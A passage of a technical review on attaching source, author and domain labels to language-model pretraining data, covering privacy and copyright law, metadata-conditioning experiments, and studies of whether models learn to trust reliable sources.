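*EDPS v SRB* also clarified that coded data remain personal for whoever holds the key. For another recipient, they are personal only if that recipient could realistically identify the people. Identifying forum posters is often easy, because the original thread is still online with their usernames.

Role labels reveal less, though "transport minister" plus a date identifies one person. Being identifiable matters little for a minister speaking in office, but more for the only doctor in a village. Party labels reveal political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly, but members of parliament have made their party public themselves. A caller to a religious radio station may not have expected anyone to keep a permanent record of their faith. The GDPR does not cover the dead, so labelling most old books by author does not raise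 this problem.

### Removing personal information without breaking the labels

Standard cleaning can remove speaker labels. FineWeb's pipeline, for example, replaces email addresses, which are the author labels in a mailing-list archive. A team that runs the same filter first will lose the connection between a person's messages. It should assign each author a code, such as "poster 3", before it removes the addresses. It should also replace names in the text with these codes, so that a message labelled "poster 3" doesn't end with "Best wishes, Dana Whitlock".

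If rivet77 asks the team to delete all their posts, the team can find them only if it kept the link between the username and the code, but keeping that link means it still holds personal data. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that no longer needs to identify people doesn't have to keep identifying information just to answer such requests. A team can therefore destroy the link if it uses only thread-level labels. If it uses names or fixed codes, it can't reasonably claim that it doesn't need to identify people, so it has to keep a register and honour requests.

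Deletion also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or models already trained on them. Litterer and colleagues, for example, let podcast creators request removal, but this only keeps their episodes out of new downloads of the dataset.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, so a wrong name is a legal problem as well as a training problem. This is another reason to label a speaker "unknown" rather than guess.

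### Copyright, licences and contracts

Copyright mostly affects whether the team may use the text at all, which US courts have not settled. Two federal decisions from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, favoured the developers on training, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each depended on its own facts. In *Bartz*, the judge considered training separately from the storage of pirated books. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) reports that by July 2026 two federal judges in San Francisco had reached opposite conclusions.

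In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal search tool on Westlaw material (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). The court emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers soon expected others to test its reasoning in cases that do (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Whether the reasoning applies to generative AI was still undecided on 5 November (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026).

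Storing authors' names beside their text may reduce one legal risk in the United States. Section 1202 of the copyright statute forbids deliberately removing an author's name from a work if the person doing so knows, or should know, that this will enable or conceal infringement. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York explained why the news site The Intercept could pursue such a claim against OpenAI over its articles.

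EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which rightholders can opt out of. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court of Justice on how this exception applies to language models. Szpunar treats training as copying, but finds that it doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably harm rightholders. He also calls the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The Court may therefore leave them unanswered, and his opinion doesn't bind it. A Munich court took a stricter view of memorised text in November 2025, when it held that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce.

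Opt-outs are one more reason to go back to the HTML. The PYMNTS article's page, for instance, has a "tdm-reservation" meta tag with the value 1, which reserves the publisher's rights against text and data mining. A parser that extracts bylines can read that tag at the same time.

Attribution licences require publishers to name creators, which privacy law discourages. Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons Attribution licence, anyone who shares a text has to credit the creator if the creator supplied a name, and remove the credit if the creator asks. Stack Exchange posts have a similar licence, so publishing them with the usernames replaced by codes could breach it. The team could put the credits in a separate file and use only the codes in training, but anyone with that file could match the codes to the usernames. It's unclear what credit, if any, these licences require for a trained model.

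Hansard's licence permits commercial reuse but excludes personal data, so the team still needs a basis under data-protection law for using members' names. Using the names should be fairly easy to justify for elected politicians speaking in parliament.

Contracts can be stricter than copyright. Reddit's data API terms do not allow training on users' posts without the rightholders' permission. In June 2025 X banned the use of its posts to train large general-purpose models. Stack Exchange now asks people who download its data to confirm that they won't use it to train language models, even though the posts have an open licence. Litterer and colleagues limit their podcast corpus to research use. A company would need a separate agreement for each of these sources. The agreements should mention labels explicitly, because permission to train on posts may not include permission to link them to accounts.

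### Disclosing the sources

Source labels make disclosure easier. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A team that stored a domain for every document can produce this list by counting the content from each domain. In a corpus like DCLM, a few domains supply most of the text, so the list would account for most of the corpus.

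Developers don't have to list individual works or authors in the template, so they can't cite it as a reason to keep authors' names. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. A developer whose dataset includes author labels should expect to answer yes.

### A mix the team could defend

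The team could label all the text by source and keep personal names for people who signed their work or spoke in office.

| Text | Tokens (estimated) | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All documents | 15 trillion | Domain or archive, date, and a document type marked as inferred |
| Signed articles | Up to 1.8 trillion | Author's name, if the markup and the visible byline agree |
| Forum threads and comments | 0.75 trillion | "Poster 1", "poster 2" and any moderator or owner badge |
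| Parliamentary debates and court decisions | 23 billion | Name, office and date |
| Conversations from volunteers | 0.5 billion | The labels each volunteer agreed to |

Labelling document types for the first row takes the 56,000 GPU-hours, and the HTML parser supplies most of the other labels. The parliamentary and court records could appear several times in training, as in Kandpal and colleagues' work, to make up for their small size. The volunteers could number 10,000, each contributing 50,000 tokens of messages or recorded conversation.

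The row for signed articles is the most debatable. A journalist who signs an article expects readers to connect it with their name, but a person with a small blog may not expect a company to link their name to their posts permanently. A cautious team would start with professional news sites, honour every objection and use a neutral label for personal blogs.

This mix gives up the track records of individual forum users. A model could learn that the same person wrote two posts in a thread, but not that rivet77 has been right about bridges for six years. The team could use the volunteers' text to estimate how much this loss matters, by comparing a model trained with fixed codes for the volunteers to one trained with thread-level labels. If the fixed codes gave a large benefit that role labels couldn't match, the team would have the evidence of need that the European Data Protection Board asks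 for.

If only 5% of the 2,000 sampled pages named an author, parsing all 15 billion might not be worthwhile, and the team could process only the largest sites. A licence for podcasts with verified speaker names would remove most of the errors in that chain, but the team would still have to pay to separate the voices. A ruling that every developer must treat fixed codes as personal data would further strengthen the case for thread-level labels.

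## Putting labels into training, and what they do for learning

The oldest way to add labels to training text is to put them at the beginning. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues released CTRL, a model trained on documents that each began with a "control code", such as the name of a web domain. Users could then start a prompt with the same code to get text in the style of that source. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues labelled quality instead, scoring training text with a model of human preferences and putting a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. According to Higuchi and colleagues, this made the model's writing less toxic even when the prompt had no tag.

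Those projects aimed to control what a model writes. More recent ones test whether labels also help it learn. All of them use metadata conditioning, which means training a model to predict a document given labels about that document.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the effect of a label with a short formula. Suppose a corpus mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. For an ordinary model, summing over the two sources,

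p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

Without labels, the model has to learn how each source would continue the text and recognise the source from the words so far. Suppose the opening words are equally likely to have come from Reddit or Wikipedia, and the next word is a swear word 4% of the time on Reddit and 0.1% of the time on Wikipedia. The best estimate of the chance of a swear word is then 2.05%. With the label "Wikipedia", it is 0.1%. The label makes the task easier, but the model gets no practice in recognising the source, which becomes a problem when people use the model without labels.

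### Where a label can go

The table shows the main options for one sentence from Dana Whitlock's article on Newsrelay.

| Method | What the model reads, in order | What it learns to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No label | "The bridge reopened on Wednesday." | The sentence |
| Label before the text, with loss masking | newsrelay.example, then the sentence | Only the sentence |
| Label after the text | The sentence, then newsrelay.example | The sentence and the label |
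| Document identifier | The sentence, then "document 48213" | The sentence and the identifier |
| Author grouping | Whitlock's earlier articles, then the sentence | All of the articles |

Loss masking lets a model read certain tokens without training it to predict them. If *M* is the label and *x* is the document, the loss is

−Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *M*, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

and the sum covers only the document's tokens. The model still learns how to use the label, because its predictions of the document depend on it. Masking only removes the need to guess the label itself. Nothing comes before the label, so about all a model could learn from guessing it is how common each domain is. In preliminary experiments by Gao and colleagues, training on the label tokens slightly lowered benchmark scores.

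A label after the text trains the model to work out the source from what it has just read, but it can't help the model predict that text. The training signal comes from the loss on the label, so masking that loss would remove it.

Training programs split long documents, so *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) repeated the label before every piece. It also placed the label between two reserved tokens.

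### Training with web domains

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. For the first 90% of training, each document came after its web domain. The last 10% was a cooldown on unlabelled text, so that the model would also work without labels.

The labelled model averaged 56.7 across ten benchmarks, one point above the ordinary model. An ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens also scored 56.7, which is the basis for the claim that labels save a third of the data. Scores rise slowly at this stage, so gaining one point takes a lot of text. The ordinary model gained only 1.7 points between 80 billion and 160 billion tokens.

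About half of the average gain came from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. Its score rose from 46.0 to 51.2, while three of the other nine scores fell. OpenBookQA scores can change a lot within one run. The ordinary model scored 50.2 after 48 billion tokens, higher than its final score. The team's check for random variation repeated only the last tenth of a run, so it could have missed swings like this.

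The case for a real effect is stronger when all their comparisons are taken together:

| Model size | Training text | Ordinary | With labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb, 160 billion tokens | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| 1.6 billion | C4, 160 billion tokens | 50.5 | 51.6 |
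| 3 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | DCLM, 80 billion tokens | 57.8 | 58.4 |

Each row compares only one run of each model, but the labelled model did better in all six. If labels made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. Labels therefore probably have some effect, although "a third less data" is a rough estimate from one pair of runs.

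The labelled model was no better than the ordinary model at predicting unlabelled text, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.2. Any gains appeared only in the benchmarks.

Labels may also reduce confusion between documents. Training programs usually pack several documents into one long sequence, and the team normally prevented the model from using one document to predict another. When they removed this restriction, the ordinary model's average fell to 55.0, while the labelled model's fell only to 56.6.

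Without the cooldown, a model that had seen labels throughout its training averaged only 50.3 when tested without them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 37.2, compared with the ordinary model's 64.8. Mixing in unlabelled text from the start, for a tenth of the training, also prevented this drop, but the average was slightly lower than with a cooldown, at 56.4. Cooldowns of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and one of 30% lowered the average to 56.2.

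### Steering a model with an address

The labelled model still responded to web addresses after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues invented an address for each type of benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and put it before the questions. This raised the labelled model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's average rose by only 0.1. The gain doesn't come from selecting the best addresses, because the team didn't try out different ones.

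Addresses had a larger effect when the prompt contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, the labelled model scored 54.7 without an address and 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a real trivia website. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it scored 53.6. A trivia site contains many questions with short answers, so its address may help by indicating format as well as accuracy.

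Adding the address en.wikipedia.org made both models' free writing less toxic, as measured by an automatic classifier. The effect was larger in the labelled model, whose output with the address was several times less toxic than the ordinary model's output without one.

Labels that do nothing for learning can still be useful for steering. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, labels for broad topic and format did not speed up training. But supplying a suitable one at test time raised that model's average from 46.7 to 47.5. The team also amplified the effect of labels by computing each prediction twice:

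score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

If a label raises a word's score by 2 and γ is 1.5, the score rises by 3 instead. Calculating this requires a model that works both with and without labels, which is another reason to include unlabelled text in training.

### Scrambled addresses work as well as real ones

An invented address works because it is made of familiar words. A model that has read many quiz sites has some basis for predicting what factquizmaster.com would publish. But the words don't seem to matter for learning. Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with its own random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the labelled model again averaged 56.7.

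A random string can only show that certain documents belong together, so most of the benefit seems to come from grouping. After many Newsrelay articles, a model could associate Newsrelay's string with reported speech, short paragraphs and stories about bridges. It could then use that knowledge from the first word of the next Newsrelay article.

The groups need to be reasonably specific. The average fell to 56.2 when the label was only the last part of the domain, such as "org". It was 56.8 with full addresses and 56.6 with the model-written topics. The topics group documents by content instead of by publisher, so the groups don't have to correspond to sources.

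Gao and colleagues suggest two ways grouping could help, but their benchmarks can't distinguish between them. The model might learn which groups are most useful and give them more weight, which would be a step towards learning whom to trust. Or it might better organise what it learns without judging the groups' quality.

If random strings work as well for authors as for domains, a corpus builder could replace names with codes and keep the benefit for learning. But nobody could steer the model with an invented label, because the model would have learned nothing about a new random string. Codes would also be less useful for rare sources, because a model needs several documents to learn what a code indicates, whereas a name like "county water authority" is informative the first time it appears.

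The team did not try giving each code to a random set of documents, which would have been an important control. If scores had still risen, grouping by source could not have been the reason.

### Which labels help

The first study by Fan and colleagues is a partial replication. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They left the label empty for a random 10% of documents throughout training instead of using a cooldown. The model trained with full web addresses as labels averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for an ordinary model. It reached the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens.

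That gain appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples. Without examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7. The team also tried Gao and colleagues' method, which uses domains and a cooldown, and found no gain. They suggest that differences in the data, models and test software could explain the different result. The two groups agree that web addresses can help, but disagree on how to use them.

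Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then compared more kinds of labels and put them both before and after the text. They used coarse and fine versions of the quality and topic labels. The coarse quality score is a whole number for how educational a page is, and the fine score has ten times as many steps. The coarse topic label is one of 576 combinations of topic and format, and the fine label is a free-form description of the page written by a language model.

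| Label | Average, label before text | Average, label after text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| The same five new tokens for every document | 47.1 | Not tested |

The team concludes that labels before the text help if they are fine-grained. But the number of groups can't be the whole explanation, because the fine quality score helped and the coarse topic label didn't. The filtered corpus contains only three coarse quality scores, so the fine version has about 30 values, far fewer than the 576 coarse combinations of topic and format.

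The last row is a bigger problem for the grouping explanation. Five tokens that are the same for every document can't group documents, but they produced about 40% of the gain from web addresses. The team found that the model's attention to these tokens differed between good and poor documents. A model may therefore do some of the grouping by itself if it has spare tokens. The reserved tokens that enclose a label had no effect when the label was empty.

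All these differences are small. The team averaged three runs for each kind of label that beat the ordinary model, but the ordinary model's nine scores are identical to those in the first study, so they probably come from a single run. If that run scored unusually high or low, every comparison in the table would shift.

Different parts of a web address seem to contribute different information. The domain mostly indicates a page's format and quality, while the path often summarises its topic. The full address gave an average of 47.7, compared with 47.2 for the domain alone and 46.9 for the path alone. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the full address was hardly better than the domain.

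Combining different kinds of labels didn't help. With both the web address and the fine quality score, the model learned faster at first but ended up about as good as the ordinary model. In the first study, the address plus the coarse quality score gave 46.1, worse than no label. A team with labels for domain, date and document type should therefore test them together before using them all. The team could also show the model just one label per document, chosen at random.

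Training with web addresses also seems to help a model represent writing style. Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article, using only a model's internal state. At an intermediate layer, the classifier did best on models trained with web addresses or fine-grained topic labels. This suggests that source labels can help a model distinguish authors even without author labels, although a test with 13 journalists is very small.

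### When labels make a model worse

Higuchi and colleagues found a case where labels do serious harm. In their artificial languages, the labels revealed the grammar rules for one, three or all five levels. Half of the training texts had these labels, and the rest had blanks instead. At test time, each model read the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and had to complete it grammatically.

| Levels labelled in training | Correct after 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens | After 50 tokens |
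| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

After five tokens, the ordinary model completed 81% of sentences correctly, while the model trained with full labels completed none correctly. Higuchi and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the grammar from each model's internal state. After five tokens, these did little better than chance on the models trained with three or five levels of labels. The gap had mostly closed by 50 or 100 tokens.

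Their explanation uses the same split as the formula for Wikipedia and Reddit. A model trained with labels learns how to continue a sentence when the grammar is given, but it gets less practice in recognising the grammar. This weakness appears with short prompts but not with long ones, which make the grammar easy to recognise.

Only incomplete labels improved the results for long prompts. The model with full labels did about as well as the ordinary one on prompts of 25 and 50 tokens. Half of the full-label model's training text was unlabelled, five times the share in Gao and colleagues' cooldown, so adding unlabelled text doesn't always prevent the damage.

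Short prompts seem to do less harm with real language than with these grammars. Fan and colleagues found a gain with five worked examples and almost none without them, which fits the same pattern, but their model didn't collapse on short prompts. This may be because the origin of ordinary text becomes clear sooner. A benchmark question, for instance, is recognizable as a test question from its first few words.

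When the label comes after the text, the model has to predict the source from what it has read, a skill that suffers when the label comes first. A team could put the label before some documents and after others, so that the model learns both to use labels and to predict them. *Steerable by Design* combines these two skills in another way. Its labels are features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many simpler parts. If nobody supplies the features, the model predicts them from the text and then uses its predictions as labels.

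### Training with labels or just supplying them

A model that gets a label at test time has more information than one that doesn't, and it may do better for that reason alone. To measure what training with labels adds, researchers need to give both models the same information at test time.

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) made this comparison with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At each size, one model trained on news articles that began with the web address, country and continent, and another trained on the same articles without labels. The test had 1,700 questions whose answers differ by country, such as which agency releases census figures. Each model answered every question twice, with a different country in the prompt each time, and passed the question if it preferred the right local answer both times.

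| Model size | Passed, trained without labels | Passed, trained with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Training with labels added 1.7 percentage points to the smaller model's score and 2.8 to the larger model's. The team concludes that the benefit grows with size, which is true in percentage points, but the relative gain fell from 29% more passes for the smaller model to 13% more for the larger one. Size mattered much more than labels, since the larger model without labels did far better than the smaller one with them.

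On the same questions, Mukherjee and colleagues report larger gains in ordinary accuracy, 6.7 points for the smaller model and 9.2 for the larger one. Each gain compares a model that had labels in both training and testing with one that had none, so it combines the effect of training with the effect of extra information in the prompt.

### Placing one author's texts together

The same distinction matters for author grouping. *Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) defines its task as predicting each word from the earlier words in the same post and from the author's previous posts.

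They built a model called HaRT from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. HaRT reads an author's posts in blocks of up to 1,024 tokens and keeps a summary of the author, *U*, as a list of numbers. After each block, it updates the summary:

*U*ᵢ = tanh(*W*₁*U*ᵢ₋₁ + *W*₂*H*ᵢ)

*H*ᵢ represents the block the model has just processed, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned weights, and tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1. The summary influences how the model processes the next block. The team trained HaRT on Facebook posts and tweets from about 96,000 people.

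HaRT predicted posts better than a version of GPT-2 trained on the same data. But that version learned from one post at a time, without the summary or the author's earlier posts, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The 2026 study by Soni and colleagues does much better at separating the effect of grouping texts by author from the effect of training on those texts. Besides the version of Llama 3.1 trained on the grouped texts, the team trained another version on the same texts, presented separately. They tested both versions and the original Llama by training simple classifiers on the models' internal states. Six of the tasks concern a single text, such as predicting the star rating from a review, and the table gives their average score. Another task is to identify a blogger's occupation. All scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

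| Further training | Author's other texts supplied in the test? | Average of six text tasks | Occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 61.5 | 47.5 |
| None | Yes | 59.7 | 53.6 |
| Texts read separately | No | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Texts read separately | Yes | 60.8 | 54.0 |
| Texts grouped by author | Yes | 63.0 | 54.7 |

The original Llama did worse on the text tasks when it was also given the author's other texts. Grouped training removed this drop, and the grouped model beat the separately trained one by 2.2 points when both had those texts. But the separately trained model did just as well when it read only the text in question, so on these six tasks grouping taught the model to handle an author's other texts but gave it no overall advantage. On the four review tasks, where most authors had several earlier texts, the grouped model was ahead by 0.7 points.

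Most of the improvement on occupation came from giving the model more text. Supplying a blogger's other posts raised the original Llama's score by 6.1 points. With the same posts available, grouped training scored only 0.7 points higher than separate training.

Even the 2.2 points may not be due entirely to authorship. The separately trained model processed texts of at most 200 tokens, while the grouped model processed sequences of up to 8,192. Training on long inputs could explain part of the difference. A third version, trained on long sequences of texts by unrelated authors, would help show whether it does.

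When the team also adjusted the models for each task separately, with the author's other texts available, grouped pretraining gave no consistent benefit. For occupation, the grouped model was ahead by 5.2 points in one run, but only by 1.1 and 0.5 in two others.

These experiments all tested a small change to a model that had already been trained. The further training adjusted a number of parameters equal to about 0.17% of the model's total, on less than a billion tokens. Grouping text by author from the start of pretraining could have a larger effect.

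### Teaching a model to name its sources

A label placed before the text but masked from the loss teaches a model to write like a source, but doesn't train it to name one. For that, the label has to count towards the loss. In 2024 Khalifa and colleagues proposed source-aware training, which adds document identifiers to the text in a short stage after pretraining so that the model can cite what it learned from. *Beyond URLs* describes how they tried putting the identifier before the document, after it and at several points within it. Repeating the identifier could help because a question usually concerns one fact in a document, and an identifier at the end may be far from that fact.

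Memorising unique identifiers takes a lot of a model's capacity when the corpus is large. With 15 billion pages, each arbitrary identifier contains about 34 bits of information, so together they would fill 64 gigabytes. The weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up about 60 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, so a model that size could not memorise every identifier and still have room for the documents.

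Web domains are more practical because many pages share one. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, putting addresses after the text did not lower the average benchmark score, which was 46.8 with them and 46.7 without. A team could therefore add this kind of training without lowering its benchmark scores.

A model that names a source this way is still predicting it. If asked who said that the bridge was safe, the model might name the ministry's website because the sentence sounds official, even if it learned the quotation from Newsrelay. If the corpus stores the source beside each document, researchers can look up the answer and measure how often the model is right.

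### Labels in a large commercial model

At least one company, StepFun in China, has used labels in a large training run. Its *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, pretrained on about 17 trillion tokens. Each training text began with a readable label that gave its type (such as book, paper, code or web page), language, domain and source.

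StepFun trained its model to predict these labels along with the text for roughly the first fifth of pretraining. It then masked the labels out of the loss, assuming the model had already learned how to use them. Gao and colleagues masked the labels from the start.

This shows that labelling is practical at full scale, but not how much it helps, because StepFun's account of the method includes no comparison with an unlabelled model. Gao and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison among these studies, using an 8-billion-parameter model, and StepFun trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. After that much text, an ordinary model may recognise most sources so quickly that labels add little. StepFun tested other design choices on a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training that model once with labels and once without would show whether the savings last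 beyond small experiments.

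## What a model could learn about which sources to trust

The models that Gao and colleagues trained on text labelled with web domains did slightly better on benchmarks, but those benchmarks can't show whether the models had learned to trust some domains more than others. A model can learn how a source writes and what it claims without treating any of the claims as true.

### Predicting a claim and believing it

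Suppose a corpus contains a forum whose members insist that the Earth is flat. After "The Earth is", a well-trained model should predict "flat" when the label names that forum and "round" when it names an encyclopedia. Both predictions lower the loss, so training doesn't force the model to choose between them. The model trusts a source if claims from that source in its training data change its answers elsewhere, for example in a conversation that mentions no source.

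Next-token training directly rewards a model only for predicting the text. If an article on Newsrelay, the invented news site, gives the wrong date for the bridge closure, the loss is lowest when the model predicts that date.

A model benefits from storing Newsrelay's claims as facts only when it predicts other documents. An engineer's report or a court decision may mention a closure that Newsrelay reported, and a model that has stored the claim can then predict that text better. If other documents usually contradict Newsrelay, storing its claims as facts makes those predictions worse. Training therefore favours storing a source's claims as facts only as far as they help to predict text from elsewhere.

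### What it is worth to know the source

Suppose half of the claims in a corpus come from source A and half from source B. Other documents agree with A 95% of the time and with B 60% of the time. The model is given a claim from one of the two sources about a yes/no question, such as whether a bridge was open on Tuesday, and must predict the answer in another document. Without the claim, yes and no would be equally likely.

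If the model doesn't know who made the claim, it can only expect agreement at the average rate, 77.5%. The average loss, in bits, for an event with probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| What the model knows | Chance of agreement it should expect | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No claim | – | 1.00 bit |
| The claim, but not its source | 77.5% | 0.77 bits |
| The claim and its source | 95% for A, 60% for B | 0.63 bits |

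The last figure is the average of H(0.95), which is 0.29, and H(0.60), which is 0.97. Knowing the source therefore saves about 0.14 bits per prediction. Without the label, the model relies on B so much that its average loss after B's claims is 1.08 bits, which is worse than if it ignored them.

Source labels help more when the sources disagree. Suppose A is right 95% of the time and B 60%, and their errors are independent. If A says yes and B says no, the odds in A's favour are (0.95 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.60), or about 13 to 1. A model that can't tell which claim is A's is left at even odds, so the labels reduce its uncertainty by 0.62 bits.

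Savings like these are tiny compared with the total loss on a thousand-token document, which is roughly 3,700 bits. If the document contained one such prediction, the 0.14 bits saved would be 0.004% of that loss. Most of what a model learns from a source label is therefore probably about style and topic.

The model also has to connect the claim with the document that confirms it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test* that models often don't see several documents at once in training, let alone several on the same subject. A model therefore usually has to remember the claim, and who made it, from much earlier in training. Placing articles about the same event next to each other in the training text would let the model compare them directly.

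### Two news sources that disagree

A small experiment shows that a model can pick out the better source from this kind of evidence. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had two conflicting descriptions, one labelled "TechNews" and the other "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unlabelled descriptions that matched one of the two. The model then had to describe the other 20.

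| Unlabelled descriptions that matched TechNews | Test answers that matched TechNews |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The results are averages over five training runs. The model nearly always gave TechNews's version, even when TechNews was right only three times out of four. But this test only required the model to repeat a description. Early results were inconclusive when the team tried a test in which the model had to behave like the chatbot.

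### Random tags that mark reliable statements

In that experiment, the model may have stored both descriptions equally well and chosen between them when it answered. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) tested whether a source's record also changes how much a model later absorbs from it, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is "implicit" here because ordinary training produces it without a method designed to do so.

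The team started with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases. A definition linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands in for a source. Other training items were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did or where xyz lived. The tags were random six-character strings, so the model had learned nothing about them beforehand.

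| Stage | Tag before the definition | Questions and answers about the alias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Reliable | Agree with the definition |
| First | Unreliable | Contradict the definition |
| Second | Reliable, unreliable or new | None |

The second stage used new people and new aliases but included no questions and answers, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The team then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition.

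The model did better on aliases that had the reliable tag. The gap was small, but it held up across 20 runs, each with fresh aliases, tags and groups of people. The training loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags, so the model made more use of the reliable source's claims even though it predicted them no better.

The training updates may explain part of this. During the first stage, the team measured the gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the model's parameters. For definitions with the reliable tag, these were more similar to the gradients for the related questions, so learning such a definition would also make the model's answers to those questions more accurate. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as an inference that a source is reliable, since this would explain the answers the model has seen.

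Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested less dependable tags. The tags had no effect when each came before correct and wrong definitions equally often, and their effect grew as they became more dependable. When the tags were 95% dependable, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the wrong ones. A model could absorb a mostly reliable newspaper's rare errors in the same way.

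Wrong labels also weaken the signal. The estimated error rate for podcast speaker labels is about 21%. If the labels for sources A and B were wrong that often, knowing the label would save only 0.04 bits instead of 0.14.

The effect first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, perhaps partly because larger models know more about the famous people. A very small model trained from scratch on an artificial number task showed a weak version of the effect, so pretraining on web text isn't necessary for it. When the tag came at the end of the definition, the effect was weaker on questions about a person's life and absent when the question asked for the name. This is a reason to put source labels before the text.

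When the team asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger than before. But the model did even better with the brand-new tag, which had no record, than with the reliable one. The team could not explain this, and the reliable tag came out ahead when they combined the two stages into one. The model's answers to the direct questions may mean it had learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag. In that case, a label with a good record might have little advantage over an unfamiliar one.

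### Useful text among junk

A label can also influence what a model stores in its limited memory. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on synthetic biographies. One eighth of the training text described people whose biographies appeared 100 times each. The rest was junk biographies of so many other people that the model rarely saw the same person twice. The junk cut how much a model could store about the first group by a factor of about 20. When the researchers put the same special token in front of every biography in the first group, the factor fell to about 2.

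The model learned that the text following the token was worth storing, though nothing in the training data explained the token. It might learn the same about a web domain. But the biographies were useful because they were repeated, and the junk was no less true. The experiment supports the idea that source labels help a model select what to remember, which could account for some of the benchmark gains from web domains. It doesn't test whether a model can use labels to separate true claims from false ones.

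### Flagging errors instead of masking them

A team that distrusts a source but wants to keep its text could use loss masking, so that the model reads the text without learning to predict it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fail because each token in training is both a target that the model learns to predict and context for the tokens that follow.

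If an error changes "The bridge reopened on Wednesday" to "The bridge reopened on Friday", masking "Friday" stops the model from learning to write it there. But the model still reads "Friday" when it predicts the next sentence, and learns false connections from the error.

Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in web text, either at random or with plausible words chosen by a small language model. They could put the errors only in the targets, only in the context, or in both. For a GPT-2 model trained on 9 billion tokens, plausible errors did less harm than random ones in the targets but more harm in the context. Plausible errors also did more harm in the context than in the targets.

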